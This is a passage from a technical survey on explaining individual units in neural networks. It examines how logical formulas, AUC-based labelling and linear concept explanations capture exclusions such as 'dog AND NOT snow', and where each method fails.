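Mu and Andreas applied the same search to a model that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They probed it with 10,000 such pairs. Most concepts record whether a common word or a part of speech appears in one of the sentences, and a few record how many words the two share. Here a unit fires whenever its activation is above zero. "NOT" applies to a whole sentence, so it can't refer to only one part of the input as it does in a picture.

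Unit 870 has the formula

((((NOT hyp:man) AND pre:man) OR hyp:eating) AND (NOT pre:woman)) OR hyp:dancing,

where "pre" and "hyp" stand for the premise and the hypothesis. Its core is that "man" appears in the premise but not in the hypothesis. The unit pushes the model towards the answer "contradiction", which is a crude shortcut: a hypothesis that no longer mentions the man often describes somebody else. The IoU is only 0.123, and one of the unit's strong activations shows part of what the formula misses. The premise is "A guy pointing at a giant blackberry" and the hypothesis is about a woman tearing down a display. The unit fires, but the formula predicts silence because the premise has "guy" instead of "man".

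Other exclusions in this model look accidental. Unit 39 fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody", with an IoU of 0.465, and its formula adds that the premise must not contain "hair", an adverb or "'s". There is no obvious reason for "hair" to matter. Probably few pairs have "nobody" in the hypothesis and "hair" in the premise, and if the unit happened not to fire on most of them, the condition for AND NOT would hold. The search does not test whether such a gain is due to chance.

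A negating word can also appear in a formula as an ordinary concept. Unit 386 fires when the hypothesis contains "not", "no" or "only", among other things, but its formula has no NOT operator.

Friedman and colleagues' absence rules for newer language models have the same form. These rules come from the model's weights, so they are predictions about what the unit does, whereas the formulas summarise what it did on a dataset.

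### Why NOT needs a positive concept

La Rosa and Gilpin allow "A AND NOT B" but not "NOT B" alone or "A OR NOT B". They require that an operator never produce a 1 from two zeros. OR, AND and AND NOT all give 0 at a pixel with neither A nor B, but "A OR NOT B" gives 1. La Rosa and Gilpin note that earlier work made the same restriction without stating it.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* restricts the operators in its formulas because of how it searches. It aims to find the formula with the highest IoU, which beam search can miss, without computing every IoU. It estimates the scores from counts of labelled pixels. With the permitted operators, every pixel that a formula covers has at least one of the formula's concepts, so these counts include it. "NOT B" would also cover pixels with no label, which the counts would miss. The paper's conference slides list operators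 without this restriction as future research.

For image units, the restriction excludes few good explanations, because a NOT on its own covers almost the whole dataset. If B covers a tenth of all pixels, "NOT B" covers nine tenths. A unit that fires on 0.5% of all pixels can reach an IoU of at most 0.005/0.9, or about 0.006, far below the 0.04 that Network Dissection requires of a detector. In the small example, "NOT snow" covers 950 inputs and the unit fires on 95 of these, so the IoU is 0.10.

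This restriction is a bigger problem for a unit that fires on everything except B. "NOT B" would describe the unit exactly, but the permitted operators can only approximate it by adding AND NOT B to a positive concept that is present almost everywhere. The sentence model seems to contain such units. Four of them share the formula "pre:NN AND (NOT overlap-50%) AND (NOT hyp:outside)". The first concept only requires a singular noun in the premise, which most premises probably have. The formula therefore mainly excludes sentence pairs that share many words or have "outside" in the hypothesis.

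### Formulas for weaker activations

La Rosa and colleagues introduced *clustered compositional explanations* to include the moderate activations that the 0.5% threshold discards. They sort a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with a standard clustering algorithm and search for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each range. To speed up the search, they first estimate the IoU of candidate formulas and compute it exactly only for the promising ones. For the ordinary top range, this cut the number of exact computations per unit from about 40,000 to 129, and the time from over an hour to less than two minutes.

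Finding a separate formula for each range of activations can reveal partial suppression. The unit in the earlier example has an activation of 3 on dogs and 2 on dogs in snow. With a single threshold of 1, its formula is "dog". With one range around 3 and another around 2, its formulas are "dog AND NOT snow" and "dog AND snow", which together show that the unit responds less strongly to dogs in snow.

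But a NOT in the formula for a lower range is ambiguous, because the mask leaves out activations above the range as well as those below it. Suppose snow had the opposite effect and raised the activation from 2 to 3. The formula for the range around 2 would then be "dog AND NOT snow", even though snow strengthens the response. Readers need the formulas for the higher ranges to tell the two cases apart.

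The lowest range contains little information. Its formulas have the highest mean IoU, 0.27 against 0.09 for the top range, but they are mostly combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey" that cover nearly every picture. La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula in every range of untrained networks, so they treat these as default labels for activations with no specific meaning. In ResNet-18, 93% of units have a default label in the lowest range, and none have one in the top two. Higher ranges tend to have more specific formulas. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises, and La Rosa and colleagues regard the specialization that Mu and Andreas found as an instance of this trend. However, when a concept suppresses a unit completely, ReLU sets the activation to zero, and no range includes it because the clustering leaves out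 zeros.

### Ranking whole images instead of matching pixels

Labelling every pixel is expensive, and the IoU requires a threshold. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, avoid both. Their method, INVERT, needs only labels for whole images and reduces each unit's output to one number per image, usually its average over the picture. It scores a formula by the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUC). This is the share of pairs, each made of one image that fits the formula and one that doesn't, in which the fitting image has the higher activation:

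AUC = (pairs ranked correctly) / (n₁ × n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of fitting and non-fitting images. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives 0.5. In the small example, "A" has 95 × 900 correctly ranked pairs out of 100 × 900, because ties count as failures, so its AUC is 0.95. "A AND NOT B" again raises the score to 1.

INVERT also uses beam search, but its vocabulary contains each concept and its negation. The search joins these with AND or OR, so "A OR NOT B" is possible in principle, but a formula may cover at most half of the dataset. Bykov and colleagues mainly used 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 50 in each class, so the negation of a single class covers 99.9% of the images. The limit therefore excludes almost every NOT that isn't joined to another term by AND.

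Unlike IoU, AUC does not penalize a formula for covering too many inputs. Apart from ties, the AUC of "NOT B" is 1 minus the AUC of "B", so if a concept strongly suppresses a unit, its negation will have a very high AUC. For example, the dog unit's values before ReLU, which are lowest for snow without dogs, give "NOT snow" an AUC of 0.91. This score is useful evidence about suppression, but the limit of one half would discard the formula because it covers 95% of the inputs.

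The two scores can also lead to very different formulas. Bykov and colleagues compared them on a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with formulas of three concepts:

| Search maximises | Mean IoU | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.085 | 0.82 |
| AUC | 0.003 | 0.998 |

AUC favours narrow concepts that fit a few strongly activating images, and INVERT has an optional minimum concept size to counter this. An exclusion found with one score may therefore be missing from the formula found with another. The labels also matter, because ImageNet's classes don't overlap and excluding one from another changes nothing. AND NOT only has an effect with the 473 broader categories that Bykov and colleagues added.

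Unlike the IoU methods, INVERT includes a statistical test, which checks whether the AUC of the whole formula differs significantly from 0.5. The formula "dog AND NOT snow" could pass because of "dog" alone, so passing doesn't show that "AND NOT snow" contributes anything.

AUC also depends only on the order of the activations. If a unit has an activation of 2 on dogs in snow, 3 on other dogs and 0 on everything else, "dog" and "dog AND NOT snow" both have a perfect AUC of 1, so AUC can't distinguish between them. To describe this unit properly, an explanation has to predict the size of the activation, as linear explanations do.

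## When the NOT in a formula is empty or misleading

If the probing dataset in the small example had no pictures of dogs in snow, the unit would fire on all 95 dogs, and "dog" would have an IoU of 1. So would "dog AND NOT snow" and "dog AND NOT submarine", because all three formulas would cover the same inputs. None of those inputs would show what the unit does when a dog and snow appear together.

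If nothing in the dataset has both labels, "A AND NOT B" matches the same items as "A", so the exclusion is empty. La Rosa and Gilpin give "cat AND NOT dog" as an example. A reader will probably assume, wrongly, that the dataset has cases of A with B on which the unit did not activate.

### Concepts that never meet

Empty exclusions are easy to write because most pairs of concepts never overlap. Rare concepts seldom meet by chance. If A and B occur independently, in shares p_A and p_B of n inputs, the expected number of inputs with both is

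n · p_A · p_B.

In the small example, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5, which is the number of dogs in snow. If each concept were present in only 1% of the inputs, the expected number would be 0.1.

Labels for pixels create another problem. If annotators give each pixel only one object label, no pixel is labeled both dog and snow, so the NOT in "dog AND NOT snow" excludes nothing, even in a dataset full of photographs of dogs in snow. If the labels applied to whole images, as they do in the small example, the NOT would exclude those photographs.

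La Rosa and Gilpin use three datasets. Two of them, Cityscapes (25 concepts) and an extended version of ADE20k (847 concepts), have no overlapping labels, so AND NOT excludes nothing, AND covers nothing, and only OR can improve a formula. The third, Broden, has 1,198 concepts and many overlaps, but a large part of these involve scene labels, which cover the whole picture, or colours. Every AND NOT example that they print for a real unit includes at least one scene or colour.

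Masks made by a model could make it easier to fill gaps in the labeled data. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces human labels with masks from a segmentation model, which marks any concept the researcher names. A researcher who doubts "dog AND NOT submarine" could collect pictures of dogs on submarines and have the model label them. But if the model gives each pixel only one label, the exclusion will still be empty.

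A formula with an empty NOT has the same IoU as the formula without it, so a search can return either one. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin set the score of formulas with an empty NOT to zero. They check whether B overlaps with anything to the left of the NOT, so an exclusion can pass if it is meaningful for one concept on the left and empty for another.

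### Finding the best formula with certainty

La Rosa and Gilpin came across these partly empty exclusions while studying how often beam search misses the formula with the highest IoU. To measure this, they needed a search that is certain to find that formula.

Their solution starts from the form of the IoU introduced earlier, I / (N + E), where I counts the pixels that the formula shares with the unit's mask, N is the size of the mask and E counts the formula's pixels outside it. They split I and E according to how many labels a pixel has:

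IoU = (I₁ + I₂) / (N + E₁ + E₂)

The subscript 1 stands for pixels with exactly one label and 2 for pixels with several. No two concepts share a pixel with one label, so for these pixels OR adds the counts from its two sides, AND gives zero, and AND NOT keeps the count from its left side. The search can therefore calculate I₁ and E₁ for a new formula from counts it already has.

I₂ and E₂ depend on which pixels the two sides share, but the counts for each side still limit both values. For example, "AND NOT B" can't remove more of A's surplus pixels than B has outside the unit's mask, so at least E₂(A) − E₂(B) of them remain.

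The small example shows how this saves work, using inputs instead of pixels. There are 95 inputs with only the label "dog", 45 with only "snow" and 5 with both. The unit fires on the 95 inputs labeled only "dog", so N is 95, and "dog" has an IoU of 0.95.

- "Dog AND snow" loses every input with one label. The unit fires on none of the others, so the IoU is 0.
- "Dog OR snow" includes the 45 inputs with only snow and at least 5 with both labels. Its IoU can't exceed 95/145, or 0.66.
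- "Dog AND NOT snow" keeps the 95 dogs and might remove all 5 surplus inputs, so its IoU could be as high as 1.

Only the last formula can beat "dog", and the search has ruled out the other two without comparing any masks.

For longer formulas, the search also estimates an upper limit on the IoU that a partial formula could reach with more concepts. It always works on the most promising candidate and discards any candidate whose upper limit is below a score that another is guaranteed to reach. The upper limits are never too low, so the search can't discard the best formula.

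On ResNet-18 with Broden, this search estimated the IoU of over 100 million candidate formulas per unit but computed it exactly for only 47 on average. It took about 96 minutes per unit, slightly less than an ordinary beam search. The guarantee covers formulas of up to three different concepts, added one at a time with OR, AND or AND NOT. A better explanation may still exist outside those limits or need a concept that Broden doesn't label.

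### Different exclusions with almost the same score

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the results with those of beam search for the last convolutional layer of three networks trained on scenes. The IoUs below are averages over the units where the two searches returned different formulas.

| Network | Units with different formulas | The same, without ties | IoU, beam search | IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
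| ResNet-18 | 9% | about 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | about 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | about 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

They call all of these beam-search formulas non-optimal, but some reach the highest IoU with the same concepts in a different arrangement. The third column excludes these ties. Their beam search kept only 5 candidates at each step, whereas Mu and Andreas kept 10, so the original method probably misses the optimum less often.

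Beam search's errors can change a formula's meaning considerably, even though the gains in IoU from correcting them are tiny. When the two searches chose different concepts, the formulas often involved AND or AND NOT. La Rosa and Gilpin print the first nine differing units of each network, without selecting them. Of these 27 units, 14 have a NOT in the formula from beam search and only 5 have one in the optimal formula. In 10 units only the beam search formula has a NOT, and in one unit only the optimal formula does.

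| Unit | Beam search | IoU | Optimal search | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 87 | (alley OR corridor) AND NOT wall | 0.0791 | (floor AND corridor) OR alley | 0.0908 |
| DenseNet-161, 22 | (attic AND NOT floor) AND NOT bed | 0.0473 | (wall OR ceiling) AND attic | 0.0537 |
| AlexNet, 20 | (person AND NOT black) AND NOT brown | 0.0287 | (grey OR white) AND person | 0.0293 |
| ResNet-18, 45 | (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof | 0.1632 | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof | 0.1633 |

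In the first three rows, the NOT seems to describe something positive indirectly. The label "corridor" covers the whole picture, and removing the walls leaves the floor, among other things. The optimal formula includes the floor directly. Somebody who had only the first formula might look for a reason why walls would inhibit the unit.

AlexNet's unit 20 shows how this can happen. The optimal formula begins with "grey OR white", which covers a huge number of pixels in all kinds of pictures and must have a very low IoU by itself. Beam search would drop it before adding "person". If the search starts from "person", it can't add "grey OR white" as a group because it adds one concept at a time, so the closest it can get is to exclude black and then brown.

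The two formulas for unit 45 exclude different concepts. The optimal search excludes garages rather than manufactured homes because this raises the IoU by 0.0001. The guarantee of optimality holds, but a few more photographs in the dataset could easily reverse the choice. An optimal formula can therefore contain a nearly arbitrary exclusion.

### An exclusion that is only partly tested

In ties, both formulas cover the same pixels, or at least equally good ones, so the IoU can't show which is better. La Rosa and Gilpin discuss a unit for which beam search returned

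(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room,

while the optimal search returned

(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit.

"Ball pit" and "dining room" are both scene labels, and no picture in the dataset has both. The dataset therefore can't show whether the unit responds to ball pits in dining rooms, although the first formula seems to rule this out. The exclusion has been tested for flowers, because some pictures show flowers in dining rooms.

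| Pixel shows | In the dataset? | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball pit | yes | fires | fires |
| Flower outside a dining room | yes | fires | fires |
| Flower in a dining room | yes | silent | silent |
| Ball pit in a dining room | no | silent | fires |

The formulas disagree only in the last row, which has no pictures. Beam search had already joined "ball pit" and "flower" when it added the exclusion, so it couldn't apply the NOT to flowers alone.

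La Rosa and Gilpin write that the optimal search identifies the alignment correctly here. But its formula also predicts that the unit would fire on a ball pit in a dining room, which hasn't been tested. I₁, I₂, E₁ and E₂ are the same for both formulas, so IoU can't be used to choose between them. The second formula is still the better description, because it doesn't imply that anyone has seen the unit ignore such a ball pit.

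The same pattern appears in 3 of the 27 printed examples. For unit 91 of ResNet-18, beam search returned "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky" and the optimal search returned "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent", both with an IoU of 0.0611. A pasture scene includes the sky above the field, but a tent is an object with its own outline, so excluding the sky from it probably removes nothing.

One can find these cases without an optimal search by applying the NOT to each concept in the bracket separately and counting the pixels it removes. If the count for a concept is zero, the NOT can be dropped for that concept. A very low count is also worth reporting, because an exclusion based on two photographs is only slightly better supported than an empty one.

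### Pasting the negated concept into a picture

An exclusion can be based on thousands of pixels without being evidence that the excluded concept suppresses the unit. Hesse and colleagues tested for suppression in the pasting experiment described earlier, in which they pasted a patch into a corner of the 100 images that activate a channel most. They used the least activating patches, the most activating patches, random patches and patches that show the concept negated in the channel's formula, all 48 by 48 pixels. They obtained the formulas with Mu and Andreas's method, using a setting that limits the search to save time.

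Not every formula contains a NOT, so the last two rows cover only the channels for which the search found one.

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Random, channels with a NOT | 2.53 | 0.15 |
| Negated concept, same channels | 2.51 | 0.15 |

Comparing the last two rows shows that, on average, pasting in the concept that a formula excludes lowers the activation no more than pasting in something random. Changing the patch size or the number of images made little difference. In VGG19 the negated concept always gave a slightly lower value, by 0.01 to 0.04. In ResNet-50 the two values were equal, except with the largest patches, where the negated concept gave the higher value, 0.14 against 0.13.

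The least activating patches lower the mean far more, but they are not a fair standard for the formulas because Hesse and colleagues chose them for their low activations. A negated concept only has to mark a region where the unit fires less often than in the rest of the formula.

### What a formula claims

In the formula's defense, it is meant to describe where the unit fires, not to identify a suppressor, and the IoU measures how well it does this. Mu and Andreas themselves warn against relying too heavily on their explanations as "causal proof", and Hesse and colleagues don't dispute this.

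La Rosa and Gilpin, however, write that AND NOT captures "encoded absence", Hesse and colleagues' term for suppression. If they mean the term in the same causal sense, the insertion test does not support their claim. In "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent", "NOT sky" may only correct a label that covers the whole picture, as in the highway formula discussed earlier.

The test isn't enough to conclude that negated concepts never suppress a unit. Its biggest weakness is that it pastes the patch into a corner. In "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the NOT applies only to the pixels of the water itself, and a blue patch in the corner doesn't change those. The formula therefore predicts that the patch will have no effect and the unit will keep firing on the water.

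Mu and Andreas's recoloured water avoids this problem, but they reported only its effect on the network's prediction. They also varied the size and position of the objects they pasted into other pictures, and said this is harder to do for non-blue water.

The test also measures something different from what the formula describes. Hesse and colleagues average the activation over the whole picture, while the formula concerns only the positions where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5%. If the activation at one position in a channel's 7 by 7 map falls from 5 to 1, that position may drop out of the unit's mask, but the average falls by only 0.08.

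The choice of patches and images adds more uncertainty. Hesse and colleagues describe using a patch that contains the negated concept, but a single patch of 48 by 48 pixels may not represent it well, especially if the concept is a dining room rather than a colour. When a formula contains OR, the 100 images may also match a part of it that the exclusion doesn't apply to. If the unit that responds to ball pits and flowers is most active on ball pits, pasting a piece of a dining room into those images doesn't test the exclusion, because the evidence for it comes only from flowers.

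Finally, the averages may hide a few formulas whose negated concepts do suppress the unit, but with too little effect on the mean to notice. Hesse and colleagues count how many channels the least activating patches suppress, but give no such count for negated concepts.

Pasting is still a reasonable method when the suppressor is a separate object. Hesse and colleagues used the network that had learned to rely on coloured patches beside skin lesions. When they added a patch to malignant images in the same way as in the training data, the average "malignant" output fell from −0.06 to −0.73. Their pasting method gave a similar result, −0.98. The difficulty arises with colours, scenes and other concepts that can only be added by changing the object itself or its whole surroundings.

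Another way to change the input is to hide part of the image. In La Rosa and colleagues' *label masking* measure, only the parts of an image that belong to the formula stay visible, and the score is how similar the unit's activation pattern remains. The average similarity was 0.57 for formulas of three concepts and 0.62 for single concepts, where 1 means an identical pattern. For "dog AND NOT snow", masking would remove the snow, but the score could miss that the snow had been suppressing the unit, because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the activations. If removing the snow doubled every activation, the score would still be 1.

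A better test of "A AND NOT B" would start from pictures of A on which the unit fires and add B at the place where it fires. It would then compare the change in activation there with the change caused by an equally large edit that doesn't involve B. For unit 483, this means recolouring the same water blue in one copy of the picture and, say, green in another. If only the blue recolouring lowers the activation, blue suppresses the unit.

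## Negative weights in linear explanations

The threshold used for most logical formulas discards almost all of a unit's activations. To measure how much of a unit's effect this leaves out, Oikarinen and Weng set each unit of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on ImageNet's validation photographs. On average, the 0.2% of photographs that activate a unit most account for only about 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

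These figures somewhat understate the importance of the strongest activations. The total is the sum of the sizes of all changes, helpful or harmful, so thousands of tiny changes contribute a lot. Setting a unit to zero also removes its background activation in pictures where it detects nothing in particular. Even so, a search for exclusions must cover the whole range of activations, because pictures that contain a suppressor rarely activate the unit strongly.

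### From concepts to weights

The method of Oikarinen and Weng starts with a matrix P that has one row per concept and one column per image. Each entry is the probability that the image shows the concept. One version takes these values from the dataset's labels, including broader categories such as "dog" above the individual breeds. The other uses SigLIP, a model trained to judge whether a text fits an image:

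P_ij = σ(a · t_i·v_j + a · b)

Here t_i and v_j are the lists of numbers SigLIP uses to represent concept i and image j, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The constants a and b are chosen to make these values agree with human labels. SigLIP scores each text separately. In some similar models, a higher score for "dog" would mean a lower one for "snow", so a picture of a dog in snow could seem to contain less of both. The SigLIP version has 8,438 concepts for ImageNet, mostly common English nouns.

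The next step is a regression that predicts the unit's activations q from the concepts, with one activation per image. For a channel this is the average over its map. The regression looks for the weights w that minimise

‖wᵀP − q‖² + λ(0.005‖w‖₂² + 0.99‖w‖₁).

The first term is the prediction error over all training images, and the rest is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. Oikarinen and Weng found it hard to get down to about five concepts this way, so they use the weights only as a guide for a greedy search:

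1. Take the 10 concepts with the highest weights, ignoring any already chosen or rejected.
2. Add each of them in turn to the chosen concepts and fit a small linear model without a penalty. Compute the correlation between its predictions and the real activations on separate validation images.
3. Permanently reject every candidate that raises the correlation by less than 0.02, and choose the best of the others.
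4. Repeat until there are 10 concepts or no candidate qualifies.

A final fit with only the chosen concepts, again without a penalty, gives the weights in the explanation. One ResNet-50 unit has the explanation 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47. The constant 0.47 is the predicted activation for a picture with neither concept. The whole procedure takes about 4 seconds per unit, plus half an hour to run SigLIP once on all the images.

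### How well the sums predict activations

Oikarinen and Weng scored each explanation by the correlation between predicted and real activations on images not used for fitting. They used a different, more powerful SigLIP model to estimate which concepts were present. The table gives averages for units in the second-to-last layer. CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method, describes a unit with a single concept and needs no labelled images.

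| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, labels | Linear, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (scenes) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

These results date from 2024. The SigLIP version probably scores higher because the judge is a model closely related to its own. When a model from another family was the judge, its score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, which was still the highest. A correlation of 0.38 means that the explanation accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the unit's activation. Leaving out one exclusion would make little difference to such a score.

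*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later compared explanation methods by having paid raters judge which images show a concept, then correlating these judgements with the unit's activations. Linear explanations did best overall on two vision models, ahead of newer methods that use language models to write descriptions. However, the raters judged one concept at a time, so the result supports the linear method's choice of main concept more than its use of sums of concepts.

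Explanation length also matters, because an exclusion needs at least two concepts. The SigLIP version uses an average of 4.7 concepts per unit for ResNet-50 but only 1.8 for ViT-B/16, so many of the ViT-B/16 explanations are too short to include an exclusion.

### What a negative weight measures

In the small example, the unit fires on dogs (A) except in snow (B). The linear explanation that fits its activations best is

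0.005 + 0.95A − 0.10B.

The weight is correctly negative, but its magnitude is far too small. For dogs in snow, the sum predicts an activation of 0.855, although the unit does not activate.

In a weighted sum, snow has the same effect in every picture. But adding snow to a picture of a dog lowers this unit's activation by 1, while adding it to a picture of an empty street changes nothing. Dogs appear in 10% of the pictures with snow, as they do in the whole dataset, so the best single weight for snow is 10% of −1, or −0.10. A unit that responded slightly less to every snowy picture could get the same weight.

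Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of one concept depends on whether another is present. An exclusion is an interaction, and a sum of separate effects usually can't express one. How closely the sum can approximate an exclusion depends on how common the concepts are. If A and B were still independent but each appeared in half of the pictures, the best sum would be 0.25 + 0.5A − 0.5B.

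| Inputs | Activation | Prediction, original example | Prediction, each concept in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without B | 1 | 0.955 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.855 | 0.25 |
| B without A | 0 | −0.095 | −0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

For the same unit, adding B raises the correlation from 0.58 to 0.82 in the second dataset, but only from 0.972 to 0.975 in the original example. That gain of 0.003 is below the required 0.02, so the greedy search drops snow and returns "dog" alone.

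The choice of validation images can make this worse. Oikarinen and Weng set aside 10% of the data for validation, which would be 100 of the 1,000 pictures here. There is about a 59% chance that none of the 5 dogs in snow are among them. "Dog" alone then predicts every validation picture correctly, and adding snow lowers the correlation.

Wrong labels weaken the weight further. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that their raters were wrong 13% of the time. If one such rater labelled every picture for snow, the label would go to about 124 pictures without snow and 43 or 44 with it. The weight of snow would shrink from −0.10 to about −0.025.

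The same problem affects partial suppression. On the same 1,000 pictures, the best linear explanation of the earlier unit with an activation of 3 on dogs and 2 on dogs in snow is 0.005 + 2.95A − 0.10B. Snow has the same weight here as in the explanation of the unit that snow silences completely. Linear explanations can predict any activation in principle, but this one predicts 2.855 for dogs in snow instead of 2.

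### When a sum can express an exclusion

A plain sum is enough in one case, when B never appears without A, because the sum doesn't have to account for B on its own. Suppose all 50 pictures of snow also showed dogs, so that the unit fired on the other 50 dogs. Its activation would be exactly A − B, and including B in the sum would raise the correlation from 0.69 to 1. A subcategory never appears without its parent category, so "dog − spaniel" could describe a unit that fires on every dog except spaniels. The same applies to the general features that sparse autoencoders produce through absorption, since the word "short" always starts with S.

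A negative weight can correct a label that is too broad, as many NOTs in logical formulas do, even if the concept doesn't suppress the unit. Suppose a unit responds to dogs, and the vocabulary contains "pet" and "cat" but not "dog". If every pet in the dataset is a dog or a cat, and no picture shows both, "pet − cat" matches the unit perfectly. The negative weight excludes cats from "pet", but adding a cat to a picture of a dog might still leave the activation unchanged.

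In general, the sum needs a *product term*. The dog unit's activation is exactly A − A × B, where A × B is 1 only if both concepts are present. With SigLIP, one could add the phrase "dog in snow" to the vocabulary and give it a weight of −1. This would raise the correlation from 0.972 to 1, enough to pass the 0.02 requirement. Adding every pair from 8,438 concepts would create about 36 million new concepts, but pairing only the concepts already in the explanation with the rest of the vocabulary might be enough.

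Another solution is to apply a threshold to the finished sum. In the original example, a threshold of 0.9 separates dogs without snow, which score 0.955, from dogs in snow, which score 0.855. This gives the right answer for all 1,000 pictures, but it turns the prediction back into a yes or no.

An older method avoids the problem by letting the weights change from picture to picture. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, explain a network's output as

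ŷ ≈ α₁(I) · y₁ + … + αₙ(I) · yₙ + b,

where y₁ to yₙ measure how strongly each concept appears in the image I. A second neural network chooses the weights α for each image. It might, for example, give more weight to the head of a standing bird and to the wings of a flying one. For the dog unit, the weight of "dog" could be 1 without snow and 0 with it. The sum would then be exact without any negative weight, which matters because Chen and colleagues force the weights to be positive in some applications. But the exclusion would be hidden inside the second network, and somebody would have to explain that network to find it.

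### A search that seems to favour positive concepts

The published search may miss a negative weight, even one that would improve the prediction a lot. The pseudocode by Oikarinen and Weng ranks candidates by signed weight, so a weight of 0.1 comes before −3.

Concepts with zero weight also come before every concept with a negative weight. The search runs at most 10 rounds of 10 candidates, so it can test no more than 100 different concepts. If the penalty sets most of the 8,438 weights to zero, the search will end long before it reaches the negative ones. The final fit doesn't restrict the sign, so a concept that starts with a zero or positive weight could still end up with a negative one. But a concept with a strongly negative weight in the regression would be among the last tested.

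This interpretation is based only on the pseudocode, and the program that produced the results may work differently, for example by ranking weights by size. The README for the released code, *Linear Explanations* (2024), gives commands and scores but doesn't describe the ranking. In 12 explanations printed in the paper for six units of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, all 50 concept weights are positive. This is consistent with a preference for positive concepts, but it is weak evidence because the 0.02 requirement would also remove most negative weights.

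When Oikarinen and Weng skipped the greedy search and kept the five concepts with the highest weights, the correlation for ResNet-50 hardly changed in the SigLIP version and rose from 0.29 to 0.31 in the label version. Choosing the five largest weights regardless of sign would be just as simple. This would include concepts with strongly negative weights, though probably not one like snow, with a weight of −0.10.

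Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe an image's content as a weighted sum of concepts and deliberately allow no negative weights. They argue that most concepts have no meaningful opposite. "Day" has "night", but it is unclear what the negative of "tiger" would be. They also found that antonyms do not point in opposite directions in CLIP, the image-text model they study, so their vocabulary includes antonyms as separate concepts.

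This is a good argument for their method, but it doesn't apply to linear explanations of units. Bhalla and colleagues multiply each weight by CLIP's representation of a word, so a negative weight would add the opposite of "tiger" to the description of an image. In a linear explanation of a unit, the weight multiplies the probability that the picture shows a tiger. A negative weight lowers the predicted activation for pictures with tigers, which doesn't require "tiger" to have an opposite.

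### What ReLU hides

Hesse and colleagues raise a different objection. In networks with ReLU, Oikarinen and Weng use the activations after the ReLU has set negative values to zero, so a concept that suppresses the unit looks the same as one that has no effect on it.

That is true of the 45 pictures of snow without a dog, where the dog unit would be inactive anyway. But the pictures of dogs still differ depending on whether they contain snow, so the suppression is still visible when something else would have activated the unit.

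Concepts may lower the activation more in real channels, because a channel's average over a picture is rarely zero. In the printed explanations for ResNet-50, the constants, which are the predicted activations when none of the listed concepts is present, lie between 0.40 and 0.55. A concept could therefore lower the activation noticeably even in those pictures, but not by much more than 0.5, whereas some positive weights are as high as 5.

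The pasting experiment described earlier seems to confirm this, since pasting in the least activating patches lowered the average activation even in the pictures that activate a channel most. But Hesse and colleagues measured activation before the last ReLU. If a patch lowers one position in a 7 by 7 map from 0 to −2, the average falls by 0.04 before ReLU and stays the same after it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the drop a linear explanation could detect.

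The objection is stronger when applied to the fitted weights. Before ReLU, the dog unit's value is A − B. A regression on these values would give snow a weight of −1 instead of −0.10, and adding snow would raise the correlation from 0.81 to 1, so the search would keep it. ReLU preserves the difference between dog pictures with and without snow, but it removes the evidence from the other 45 snowy pictures, and the regression then averages the effect of snow over all 50 snowy pictures.

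This suggests fitting the sum to the values before ReLU and applying ReLU to the prediction:

activation = ReLU(A − B).

This fit is exact for the dog unit, without a product term or a choice of threshold, because the example has the same form as the explanation. In a real network, the value before ReLU may depend on combinations of concepts, which a plain sum would miss. The fit would also not test whether a concept suppresses the unit, because it only measures correlation.

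### A minus sign outside the text

Negative weights have an advantage over descriptions in words, because image-text models often misread phrases such as "a dog without snow". To evaluate "0.95 × dog − 0.10 × snow", SigLIP only has to estimate whether the picture shows a dog and whether it shows snow. The weighted snow estimate is then subtracted from the weighted dog estimate.

The weight on snow can also resolve the ambiguity in "fires on dogs, not snow", because it should be negative if snow suppresses the unit and zero if snow makes no difference. But the search leaves out any concept that adds less than 0.02 to the correlation, so an explanation without a snow term could describe either kind of unit.

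## Why descriptions written by language models leave out exclusions

A description in words can state an exclusion, such as "dogs, except in snow", without a product term. But language models that describe units are usually given only inputs that activate the unit, so they have no evidence of an exclusion. They also have to summarise those inputs in a short phrase.

### From exemplars to a short phrase

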